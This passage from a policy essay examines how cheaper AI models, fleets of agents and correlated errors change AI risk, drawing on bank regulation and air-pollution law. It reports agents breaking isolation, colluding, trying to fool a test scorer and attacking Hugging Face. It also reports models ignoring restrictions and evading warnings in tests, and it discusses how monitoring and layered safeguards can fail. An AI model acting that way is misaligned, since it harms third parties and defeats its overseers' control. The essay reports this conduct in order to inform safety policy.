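The true figure for a price cut like OpenAI's could be well above one in the long run, since companies need months to build products around a cheaper model. It could be lower for AI as a whole than for one model, because some of that model's new customers come from its rivals. Any single estimate is therefore unreliable.

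The price per token is also a poor guide to what a job costs, because models differ in how many tokens they need. Infobae's *OpenAI lanza GPT-6.1 Terra para automatizar oficinas* (2026) gives the costs on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks, including those of GPT-6.1 Terra, a still cheaper model that OpenAI released on 26 October:

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.3% | $7.24 |
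| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.6% | $2.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 60.0% | $1.01 |

On this test GPT-6.1 Sol was 72% cheaper than Astra, not 80%. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that it cost about a seventh as much per task on a test of computer use. With an elasticity of 1, use would grow to 3.6 times its previous level at the first price and 7 times at the second.

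Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee instead of these prices. Their use depends on the limits in their plan, which a company can raise when its models become cheaper to run. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the November announcement of two successors, says that subscribers can get more done within their limits because the new models write fewer tokens. Exposure can therefore grow even when listed prices stay the same.

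### What the extra use replaces

GPT-6.1 Sol did not behave exactly like Astra. Digital Trends reports that in OpenAI's stress test of safety in computer use, GPT-6.1 Sol failed 4.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Astra and 17.4% for GPT-6 Sol, the model it upgraded. It also tried to get around warnings in 23.5% of cases, compared with 17.4% for Astra and 64.4% for GPT-6 Sol. The new model was nearly twice as likely to fail as Astra but about a quarter as likely as GPT-6 Sol, so the choice of baseline determines whether its failure rate rose or fell.

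Suppose customers give Astra a million tasks a month, and one in a thousand puts the model in a situation like those in the stress test. Astra fails 24 times a month. If all these customers move to GPT-6.1 Sol and use grows to five million tasks a month, Sol fails 215 times a month, about nine times as many.

But suppose customers used to give the extra four million tasks to GPT-6 Sol. That model was failing 696 times a month, so the old total was 720 failures. Moving everything to GPT-6.1 Sol cuts that total by 70%. The same release, with the same test results and the same final number of tasks, can therefore greatly increase or greatly reduce total failures, depending on whether the extra tasks are new.

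People may also have done some of the extra work before. OpenAI's example of high-volume work for Terra is reading invoices and entering the details into accounting software, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). Clerks also make mistakes when entering invoices, so Terra's error rate on those tasks should be compared with theirs. OpenAI could work out much of this from its own records, which show which customers moved from which model and how much more they now use. The stress tests are deliberately hard, so their failure rates cannot be used as estimates for ordinary work, where even the ratio between two models' rates might be different.

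### Attackers with small budgets

Accidents probably rise roughly in line with use. Deliberate misuse may not, because it depends on what attackers can afford.

Suppose that breaking into a hospital's network takes $50,000 worth of model use. Of 1,000 people who would like to try, ten have that much money and 100 have at least $10,000. If the price falls by 80%, the number who can afford the attack rises tenfold, from ten to 100, even if ordinary customers use the model only five times as much. Attackers are such a small share of customers that an elasticity measured on the whole market would not reveal the difference.

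For criminals who want money, the change can be even more abrupt. If attacking a small firm costs $500 in model use and brings in $300 on average, nobody does it for profit. If the cost falls to $100, each attack earns an average of $200, and such attacks could go from almost none to thousands. Nobody could have predicted this from data on how people behaved at the old price.

A lower price also lets an attacker afford more attempts. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an automated attacker tries repeatedly to get the model to give harmful help, and the model passes only if every attempt fails. If each attempt costs $10 and has an independent 0.1% chance of working, a budget of $1,000 pays for 100 attempts, which gives a 9.5% chance of at least one success. At $2 an attempt, the same budget pays for 500 attempts and the chance rises to 39%, about four times as high,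 even though the model is just as resistant to each attempt.

The company can limit this by closing an account after a handful of suspicious requests, so a price cut is much less worrying for a well-monitored model. A price cut also matters less where model use is a small part of the total cost. Someone who wants to make a pathogen has to pay for a laboratory, materials and months of work, so saving a few hundred dollars on tokens changes very little. It also matters less for a hostile state, which could already afford Astra.

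Defenders also pay the lower price. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that researchers using GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised OpenAI model, found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla classed as high-severity and began to fix. Cheaper models would let smaller software projects do the same kind of search.

This can more than cancel the attackers' gain. Suppose that each search of a program costs $10 and has a 5% chance of finding a certain flaw. With $200, a defender can search 20 times and will miss the flaw 36% of the time. If an attacker with the same budget searches afterwards, there is a 23% chance that the defender misses the flaw and the attacker finds it. If the price falls to $2, both can search 100 times. The defender then misses the flaw only 0.6% of the time, so the attacker's chance falls from 23% to 0.6%.

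If the defender never searches, though, the price cut raises the attacker's chance from 64% to more than 99%. Even when the defender does search, someone must write a fix and everyone must install it before the attacker arrives, and an 80% cut in token prices doesn't make those steps 80% cheaper. With GPT-6 Cyber, researchers built working attacks for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. Fixing that many flaws is a lot of work for the kernel's maintainers, and many machines run old versions for years. Cheap models are therefore most likely to help people whose software updates itself and to hurt organisations such as a small hospital with old equipment and nobody to maintain it.

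### Who can build a model

A lower price lets more people use a model, and cheaper training lets more organisations build one. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) distinguishes two effects of using data more efficiently. If a better method makes a given amount of data as useful as a larger amount was before, a developer can reach the old performance with less data (the access effect) or a higher performance with the same data (the performance effect).

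Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), applied the same idea to computing power. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 100 units of computing with today's methods. A large developer can afford 50 units and a smaller one can afford ten, so neither can build it. If efficiency doubles every year, the large developer reaches the ability after one year and the smaller one after a little over three. By then the large developer's 50 units are equivalent to 500 of today's, and it has moved on to something more powerful.

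This order of events is the most useful part of the analysis for regulators. The biggest spenders usually encounter a dangerous ability first, which gives everyone else some warning before it spreads, more than two years in the example. Defenders can use that time to prepare, but as with the lag of open models, the extra time helps less against biological weapons than against cyberattacks.

How long the warning lasts depends on how fast efficiency improves, and estimates of that rate conflict. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) found that much of the gain appears only in very large training runs and that small models have improved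 far more slowly. If this is right, the largest developers have gained more from better methods than small ones, and abilities spread more slowly than the average rate suggests.

Estimates of how fast prices fall differ even more. Epoch AI (2025), in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, estimated that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the level. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a factor of five to ten a year, and attributed about a threefold yearly gain to better algorithms rather than cheaper hardware or competition. A price can't keep falling 900-fold every year for long, so the highest figures in Epoch's range are hard to project forward.

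The recent fall in OpenAI's prices is towards the fast end of the range. Astra came out on 3 September 2026 at $7.24 per task on Agents' Last Exam, and less than eight weeks later Terra got a slightly higher score for $1.01. However, this sevenfold fall comes from one test and one company's price list. A company can also cut prices by accepting a smaller profit, which makes a model cheaper to use but not cheaper to build or run.

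### Rules that count training compute

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need the closest attention. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's frontier-model law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

A compute threshold is fixed, but better training methods keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. If an ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, ten times the EU threshold, and the requirement halves every eight months, it will fall below 10²⁵ in about 27 months. The ends of Ho and colleagues' interval give a range from about a year and a half to nearly four years. After that, a new developer could build a model with the same ability as one that is now closely regulated, and the law would not presume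 that it poses systemic risk.

Distillation can shorten the wait considerably. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the computing. If the large model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and the small one takes 10²⁴, the small one is well below both thresholds.

Lawmakers anticipated part of this. A recital of the AI Act counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data, but does not mention the computing used to train the larger model. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on criteria that include its number of users. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, expressly covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing. Covering distilled models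 was a good idea, but the limit was badly chosen because the cheapest distillations would have fallen below it.

Compute thresholds still have advantages. A developer knows roughly how much computing a training run will take before it starts, and a regulator can check the figure without deciding what counts as a dangerous ability. The thresholds also spare thousands of small companies from paperwork about models that could not do much harm. They work reasonably well for finding the first model with a new ability, but much less well for tracking that ability as cheaper models gain it.

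### Whether to exempt cheaper products

OpenAI's rules take no account of price. OpenAI treated all three price tiers of its GPT-5.6 family as High risk in both cybersecurity and biology. Help Net Security reports that Terra, which costs a tenth as much per token as Astra, reached the higher Critical level in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI kept the protections it had built for Astra. A model can reach that level by, for example, planning and carrying out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

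A system that classifies models by ability flags a dangerous model even if it is cheap, but requires nothing extra when use grows. A Critical model with five times as many users is still Critical. The system also leaves out smaller harms that add up through volume. The criteria in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) select dangers that are severe, "net new" and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy, so they exclude a slow rise in mistyped invoices or deleted files.

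The US government may have chosen a different approach. According to Semafor, people familiar with White House plans to vet AI models for cybersecurity risks told Politico that the checks would cover only US developers' top products and exempt lower-cost ones. The government was asking companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, but did not plan to publish the details. The arrangement is voluntary. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Unveils Sol Model Within ChatGPT 5.6* reports that when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after such a review, a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted".

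There is a decent argument for such an exemption. Cheap models are usually cheap because they are small and can do less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna costs a hundredth of what Astra does per token, and the company offers it for quick everyday work. A government with ten skilled testers will learn more from testing the first model that can break into a well-defended network than from testing the fifth. The access and performance effects also support the exemption, since a new ability generally appears first at the developers who spend most, and testing their models gives warning about every cheaper model that follows.

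Delay is also harmful, and more so for a product that millions of people would use. OpenAI objected to making government checks of who gets access to a new model the long-term default, arguing that they keep the best tools from cyber defenders, businesses and others who need them. If defenders must search before attackers do to benefit from cheaper models, a month's wait could do harm, at least when attackers can already use something nearly as good.

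This supports exempting weak models, or models whose abilities someone has already tested. A low price is only a rough sign of either. If officials applied the reported exemption by price alone, they would exempt Terra, which OpenAI places in its most dangerous category for cybersecurity. They would do better to exempt a model that its developer has shown to be clearly less capable than one the government has already tested, whatever its price.

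Even a model with familiar abilities needs new tests of its behaviour. Terra ignored restrictions and used unauthorised methods to finish its tasks in almost 30% of simulated runs, according to Infobae, and it took unauthorised actions in 13.75% of cases after messages from other AI agents. Help Net Security reports that Terra was still more likely than its predecessor to stay within the scope of its task. Testers could not have learned any of this from Terra's price or Astra's results.

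Cheaper models should not be exempt from safeguards either, although the commercial pressure to reduce safeguards is strongest on these models. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use for signs that the model is acting against its instructions, at what the company calls a "significant compute cost". If a monitor costs 50 cents per task, it adds 7% to the price of a $7.24 task and 50% to the price of a $1.01 task. A company that dropped the monitor to keep the price low would remove it from the model that people were about to use most.

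## Many agents at once, shared failures and rare disasters

When a model is cheap to run, its owner can run thousands of copies at once, and testing one copy may reveal little about what they do together. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, in a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote after six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

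OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. The agents looked for ways to fool the program that scored the test, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Once one agent had found a weakness there and shared it, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to use it. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the shared message board during the attack quickly joined in. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and one handed out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even given a very long time.

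A test of one agent on an impossible task might well have revealed its tendency to cheat, but could not have shown the division of labour. Suppose an agent working alone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a certain weakness. If 1,200 agents are isolated, the expected number able to exploit it is 0.12. If whichever agent finds it tells the others, there is an 11% chance that all 1,200 can exploit it, and the expected number rises to 136, more than a thousand times as many, although no agent has become better at hacking.

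The incident is weaker evidence about products on sale. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The models were also "operating under reduced safeguards", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cybersecurity classifiers switched off.

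Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the enormous record. They caught it making mistakes and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. When an investigator uses one copy of a model to check other copies, the copies may share the same faults.

### Three ways in which risks fail to add up

Adding up one accident a year from each of ten systems to predict ten a year in total can go wrong in three ways.

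In a common-cause failure, many systems fail together because they share a fault, as when one design decision made tens of thousands of Teslas roll through stop signs. The expected number of failures is still the sum of each system's expected failures, but they happen in a cluster. In an interaction, systems together do something that none would do alone, so even the expected harm can exceed the sum of the harms expected from each system separately. In saturation, an extra system adds little risk because the harm is already likely without it, as with the last of three companies racing to build a decisive AI system.

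| | Expected harm, compared with the sum of the parts | What a test of one system misses |
|---|---|---|
| Common-cause failure | The same | How many systems would fail at once |
| Interaction | Often higher | What the systems do to or with each other |
| Saturation | Lower | How dangerous the world already is |

The Hugging Face attack combined the top two rows. The agents were mostly copies of one model, and many had impossible tasks, so many started to cheat for the same reason. They then achieved more by working together.

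An evaluator who tests only a single copy of a new release can miss common-cause failures and interactions between agents, so the release can look harmless compared with its baseline. Saturation can also make a release look harmless, but for a different reason.

### The same average with a different tail

Imagine 1,000 hospitals that each use an AI system to set drug doses. Each system has a 0.1% chance per year of making an error that kills one patient, so the expected toll is one death a year. This is true whether the systems fail independently or all at once, but almost everything else about the risk depends on which it is:

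| | All failures independent | A tenth of the risk shared | All failures simultaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year with no deaths | 37% | 41% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more deaths in a year | About 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

In the independent case, ten people die in one year only if ten separate unlucky events occur, whereas a single such event in the simultaneous case kills 1,000 people.

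The middle column may be the most realistic. Each system there has a 0.09% chance of failing by itself and a 0.01% chance of failing with all the others. This small shared risk makes ten or more deaths about a thousand times as likely as in the independent case. Nuclear engineers, who have long worried about backup pumps failing for the same reason as the main ones, call the shared fraction the beta factor. Reducing only the independent errors would hardly change the chance of a disaster.

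A good record can also mislead. The hospitals with simultaneous failures have a 99% chance of getting through ten years without a death, compared with less than 1 in 20,000 if failures are independent.

Now suppose the hospitals start with 1,000 different systems that fail independently, then replace them with copies of a single system that is half as likely to fail but fails everywhere at once. Each hospital can correctly report that its new system is twice as safe as the old one, and the expected number of deaths falls from 1 to 0.5 a year. Both comparisons with the baseline favour the change, but the chance of ten or more deaths in a year rises from about 1 in 10 million to 1 in 2,000.

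Someone who cares only about the expected number of deaths would welcome it, which is defensible if 1,000 deaths together are exactly 1,000 times as bad as one, but often they are worse. If one hospital's dosing system fails, neighbouring hospitals can take its patients, but if all of them fail on the same morning, people die who would otherwise have been treated elsewhere. A large enough disaster can also prevent recovery. The French railway rule on collective accidents reflects a similar concern.

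### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

Researchers call it a "monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, by analogy with farmers who all plant one crop and can lose it to one disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even without a shock like that disease. They modelled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank applicants with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. Under fairly mild conditions, each firm does best to choose the algorithm whatever the other does, yet together they hire worse people than if both had used their own evaluators.

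A small example shows how this can happen. Two firms choose from three applicants, one excellent and two useless. Each evaluator ranks the applicants correctly half the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. Otherwise, their rankings are random. The firms choose in a random order, and the second takes the highest-ranked applicant still available on its list.

| | Chance that a given firm hires the excellent applicant | Chance that either does |
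|---|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | 45.8% | 91.7% |
| One switches to the algorithm | 54.2% for that firm, 40.8% for the other | 95% |
| Both use the algorithm | 45% | 90% |

Each firm gains by switching to the algorithm, whether or not its competitor has switched. But when both use it, the second firm works from the same list as the first, so it cannot correct the first firm's mistake with an independent judgment. The overall result gets slightly worse, by less than two percentage points in total, even though each replacement beats its baseline.

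Hiring firms might avoid this by buying models from different companies, as long as those models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do so, using two collections of multiple-choice answers. The first covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second, which covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they had different developers and designs, so the failures of AI systems may be becoming more alike as the systems improve.

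Kim and colleagues also used some models to mark the answers of others. The marking model tended to overrate models less accurate than itself because, when both made the same mistake, it marked the wrong answer as right. Companies that use AI to evaluate or monitor AI could therefore overlook the faults their systems share.

Later studies give an idea of how much independent judgement is left. If *n* estimates have errors with an average correlation of *ρ* (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), then averaging them is only as good as averaging

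*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent estimates. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model answering 50 forecasting questions. Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Trading with each other in a simulated market, they got 67.6% of the questions right, no better than one copy working alone, which got 70.2%.

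In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated unfamiliar quantities, and using different models helped only a little. Estimates from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 of them were equivalent to about 1.65 independent estimates. At that correlation, a million estimates would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

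Voting fails for the same reason. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but on average 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

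In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. This figure probably overstates how much the models fail together. Spiro measured each error as the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which was either 0 or 1 and was the same for all three models. Two forecasters who knew nothing and gave every question a probability close to 50% would therefore have almost perfectly correlated errors.

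### Shared faults or merely hard questions

Two students can both fail the hardest question on an exam without copying from each other. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) apply this idea to AI in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Raghavan wrote the 2021 paper with Kleinberg, and Garg was one of Kim's co-authors, so two of the three researchers challenging the concern helped to establish it.

Jo and colleagues reanalysed data like those Kim and colleagues had used, with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of AI models it turned slightly negative. But when they fitted the same statistical model to OpenAI's models alone, those models did not seem to share errors either, and the correlation returned once they added other companies' models. This happens because difficulty has to be estimated from the answers.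 If every AI model in the sample has the same blind spot, the analysis classes the affected questions as hard and shows no excess agreement. Jo and colleagues conclude that the data cannot establish whether the agreement comes from shared blind spots or from the difficulty of the questions.

The cause of a shared failure matters much more for the remedy than for the risk of a disaster. If a thousand dosing systems all misread the same unusual prescription, the patients are harmed at the same time whether the systems inherited the same fault or the prescription would have confused any current AI. A hospital can avoid an inherited fault by buying from another company, but if the prescription would confuse every model on the market, the hospital would need a person or a quite different kind of check.

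People's errors are correlated too. At a correlation of 0.2, ten human forecasters are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones, which is still better than 1.4. Doctors learn from the same textbooks and can all follow the same bad guideline. Spiro found some sign that models had inherited their biases from people, though this was based on only five categories of question. A fair comparison would measure how much more often the AI systems fail together than the people they replace, but few of these studies do.

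### What systems do to each other

Shared errors can do harm even when the systems never interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) focuses on AI agents that do interact, and distinguishes three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in each other's way. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to reach a compromise that would have left them all better off. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them not to.

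The ExploitGym agents colluded, but they also miscoordinated when their efforts to share equipment sometimes ended in disputes. Collusion especially worries safety researchers because many plans for controlling AI depend on one system reporting another's misbehaviour.

Agents can affect one another without exchanging messages or planning together. In the US "flash crash" of May 2010, share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, as automated trading programs reacted to one another's sales. Each program may have behaved as its owner intended. Jo and colleagues mention a slower example, in which firms that independently adopt similar pricing algorithms can end up charging customers more. People can also combine models deliberately, and Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that such combinations can be misused even when each model is safe by itself.

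Evaluators can't test every combination of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 1,200 form 719,400, before counting larger groups or the order in which agents meet. But evaluators can test a group close to its planned size, and the July incident is a good reason to do so. According to its post *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape their test environments or contact agents they should be isolated from. This resembles the real risk much more closely than a test of one agent does, though a team told to break out may not behave like hundreds of agents that gradually start cooperating while doing other work.

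### How regulators came to judge the banking system

Bank regulators faced a similar problem before the financial crisis of 2008. International rules mostly required each bank to hold enough capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses, to cover its own risks. But a bank can make itself safer in a way that makes the system more fragile. Say two banks lend to different industries, and each has a 10% chance of failing in a decade, independently of the other, so the chance that both fail is 1%. They then spread their lending across the same mixture of industries. This cuts each bank's chance of failing to 5%, but they now fail together, so the chance that both fail rises from 1% to 5%.

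Banks also shared methods for assessing credit. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who wrote that "the converging methods of credit assessment failed spectacularly" after economic conditions changed.

After the crisis, regulators added rules aimed at the whole system, known as macroprudential regulation. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, now scores each of the world's largest banks on how much damage its failure would do. The score has five equally weighted parts: the bank's size, its links to other financial firms, how hard its services would be to replace, its complexity, and its cross-border business. Each part is roughly the bank's share of the total for large banks worldwide. A bank with 4% of the total in every part scores 400 points and must hold extra capital equal to 2% of its risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments,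 adjusted for risk). The extra requirement ranges from 1% to 3.5%.

The Federal Reserve explained the logic of its own version of the surcharge in *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge* (2015). It wanted the expected damage from a giant bank's failure to be no greater than that from a large but ordinary bank's failure. If the giant bank's failure would do five times as much damage, that bank must be no more than one-fifth as likely to fail. This rule compares a bank with a baseline, but it counts the damage a failure would do to everyone else.

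Scoring each bank separately still misses the risk from many small banks that all make the same bad loans. Regulators therefore also use stress tests, which apply the same hypothetical crisis to many banks at once. In 2009, US officials tested the 19 largest banks against a single severe recession scenario. Economists have also proposed more direct measures. Adrian and Brunnermeier's CoVaR estimates how bad the financial system's losses could become if a particular bank were in trouble, and compares this with the system's losses when that bank is in its normal state.

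An AI regulator could borrow both ideas. It could demand a lower chance of failure from a model that runs in 40% of hospitals than from one that runs in 1%, even if the two score the same on every test. It could also test all the leading models on the same rare emergency, such as a corrupted drug database, and count how many fail in the same way. The first idea requires knowing who uses which model for what, and companies mostly keep that information to themselves.

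Risk is harder to measure in AI than in banking. Regulators can count a bank's loans in dollars and look up how often similar loans have gone bad, but nobody has equally good data on AI failures. Capital also absorbs a bank's loss whatever caused it, whereas money set aside for AI failures cannot undo a death. The change can also take a long time. Regulators agreed on most of these banking rules only after a crisis had shown that judging banks one at a time was not enough.

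### Why a fleet may be safer than its parts

The features that make a fleet of agents fail together can also make it easier to protect. Its owner can mix different systems, release changes gradually and correct a fault in every copy at once.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that different models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular cases, so diversity is possible in principle. The studies of shared errors suggest that buying from several companies provides only some of this diversity. Deliberately using different methods may provide more. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated descriptions of programs into precise mathematical form, and two translations were checked against each other. When both translations were wrong and in the same language, they contained the same error 25.2% of the time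 on one set of problems and 10.1% on another. Writing them in two different languages reduced this to 21.9% and 5.7%, a worthwhile improvement that still left many shared errors.

Whether it is safer to use several models or one depends on the kind of harm. If 1,000 hospitals use one model that has a 1% chance per year of failing, there is a 1% chance each year that all of them lose it. If they are split evenly among ten models that fail independently at the same rate, there is a 9.6% chance that at least 100 hospitals lose theirs, but almost no chance that all do. The second arrangement is probably better for hospitals. But if one failure is enough for catastrophe, a single well-guarded model would be safer, because each additional model is another chance of failure. This is the case when any one of ten models could give a terrorist the missing step in an attack.

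Layers of protection raise the same issue. OpenAI now relies on four, so that if one fails the others can limit the damage. If each missed 10% of dangerous actions independently, only 1 in 10,000 would get past all four. But if 1% got past every layer for some shared reason, the true figure would be at least a hundred times higher. Four AI monitors built from one model would therefore offer much less protection than four independent layers. A monitor, a network barrier and a human reviewer are less likely to miss the same actions.

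Staged release works well against faults that appear quickly. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers needed repair by hand. If the company had sent the update to 1% of customers first, it could have avoided nearly all of these crashes. It later adopted staged releases for updates of that type.

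Rare faults are much harder to catch this way. If a fault appears once in every 10,000 days of a system's operation, a trial of ten systems for 30 days has a 3% chance of revealing it. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 days of operation, such as 300 systems running for 100 days each. A small trial is also a poor test of how agents interact, because ten agents may never behave the way 1,200 did.

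Shared patches are probably the greatest advantage that AI fleets have over people. A company that finds a fault in its dosing software can correct every copy that evening, whereas thousands of doctors can still make a mistake that one doctor has learned from. If the fault kills one patient a day across the fleet and the company fixes it after a week, seven people die instead of hundreds. A fleet like this could become safer than 1,000 independent systems with the same initial failure rate, because each accident would help prevent the next one across the whole fleet.

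This advantage depends on the time between the first failure and the last. If all 1,000 systems fail in the same minute, the patch arrives too late. A company can stop a fleet very quickly, but only after someone notices the problem. OpenAI has built a control that cuts off further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to the Chinese news site ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). Yet the July message board operated for days, and OpenAI traced the behaviour behind the attack to its research environment in May, more than two months earlier, as CyberScoop reported in *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). A company can shorten that delay by looking for unusual patterns across the whole fleet, such as hundreds of agents suddenly turning to the same outside target. A monitor that watches each agent separately could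 easily miss such a pattern.

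## Limits on the total, from air pollution to AI

Air pollution regulators have a similar problem, because smoke from many factories mixes and an inspector who checks one chimney learns little about the air people breathe. In 1977 the US Congress added a programme called prevention of significant deterioration to the Clean Air Act, for areas where the air is already cleaner than national standards require. Companies can still build there, but every new source uses up part of the area's fixed allowance for added pollution. Once the allowance is gone, nobody can add more pollution unless someone else cuts theirs. The programme is a baseline-comparison standard because it limits the increase over an earlier state of the air, but the limit covers all the sources together.

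### How a new factory uses up the allowance

The allowance is called an increment. The federal regulations, as published online in eCFR's *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, set increments for sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and two sizes of fine particle. They work like this:

1. The baseline is the concentration of a pollutant in an area when the first company submits a complete application to build a large new source of it. Pollution from existing sources mostly belongs to the baseline, but large plants begun after an earlier national date count against the increment.
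2. The size of the increment depends on the area. For PM10, which means particles up to 10 micrometres across, the yearly average can rise by 4 micrograms per cubic metre in large national parks and wilderness areas and by 17 in most other places.
3. Each applicant uses a computer model to predict how much its plant would add to the air at ground level, and must show that this fits within what remains of the increment.
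4. The plant must also use the best available pollution controls, however much of the increment remains. The air must stay within the national standards as well.

In an example from Stensvaag (2006), in *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act*, three sources use up part of the PM10 increment:

| Source | Adds (micrograms per cubic metre) | Left of the 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Older plant that the state has allowed to emit more | 2 | 15 |
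| New plant | 7 | 8 |
| Small scattered sources | 3 | 5 |

If the air started at 20 micrograms, it is now at 32 and the ceiling is 37. A second new plant that also added 7 would take the air to 39, so the company couldn't get a permit for the plant as designed. It could install better filters, build somewhere else or persuade the older plant to cut its emissions. If the area were already over its limit and the new plant would add significantly to the excess, the company would have to find enough cuts to correct the whole violation before getting a permit.

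The national standards can stop a company before an area has used up its increment. For PM2.5, a finer kind of particle, the increment in most places is 4 micrograms, and the current national standard is 9, according to National Law Review. An area that starts at 6 can therefore add only 3 micrograms, not the full 4.

A limit on total air pollution lets a tenth factory emit only what the other nine have left unused. A rule that lets every AI release add 2% to the existing risk sets no limit on the total, so the tenth developer gets the same allowance as the first.

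### Where the accounting goes wrong

Stensvaag, a law professor at the University of Iowa, studied about thirty years of regulations, government notices and court cases. He concluded that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran the programme to leave as much room as possible for industrial growth. He admits that this is an impression from a limited set of documents, but his examples are specific.

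The EPA rarely measures the baseline. In 1979 a federal appeals court told the agency it could not simply dispense with monitoring, but the agency still relies mainly on listing the emissions added since the baseline date and modelling their effect. The EPA has argued that requiring a year of measurements before each application burdens companies and often serves no practical purpose. That may be true for a single plant, but the EPA's approach leaves every area without a written ceiling that residents could compare with the air outside.

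The agency also counts what a plant emits rather than what its permit allows. In one of the agency's examples, a plant may emit 600 tons of sulphur dioxide a year but emits only 300 because demand is low. Stensvaag supposes that 300 tons would add 8 micrograms and 600 tons would add 16. The yearly increment in most areas is 20, so a second plant could get permission to add 12. If demand then rises and the first plant emits its full 600 tons, the total reaches 28 without either plant breaking its permit.

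The EPA used this reasoning in a case in Indiana. The agency's model predicted that a plant emitting as much as its permit allowed would cause a rise of 98 micrograms over 24 hours, above the limit of 91. The agency proposed to approve the state's plan anyway, because the plant's actual emissions had been low enough to keep the rise under 91.

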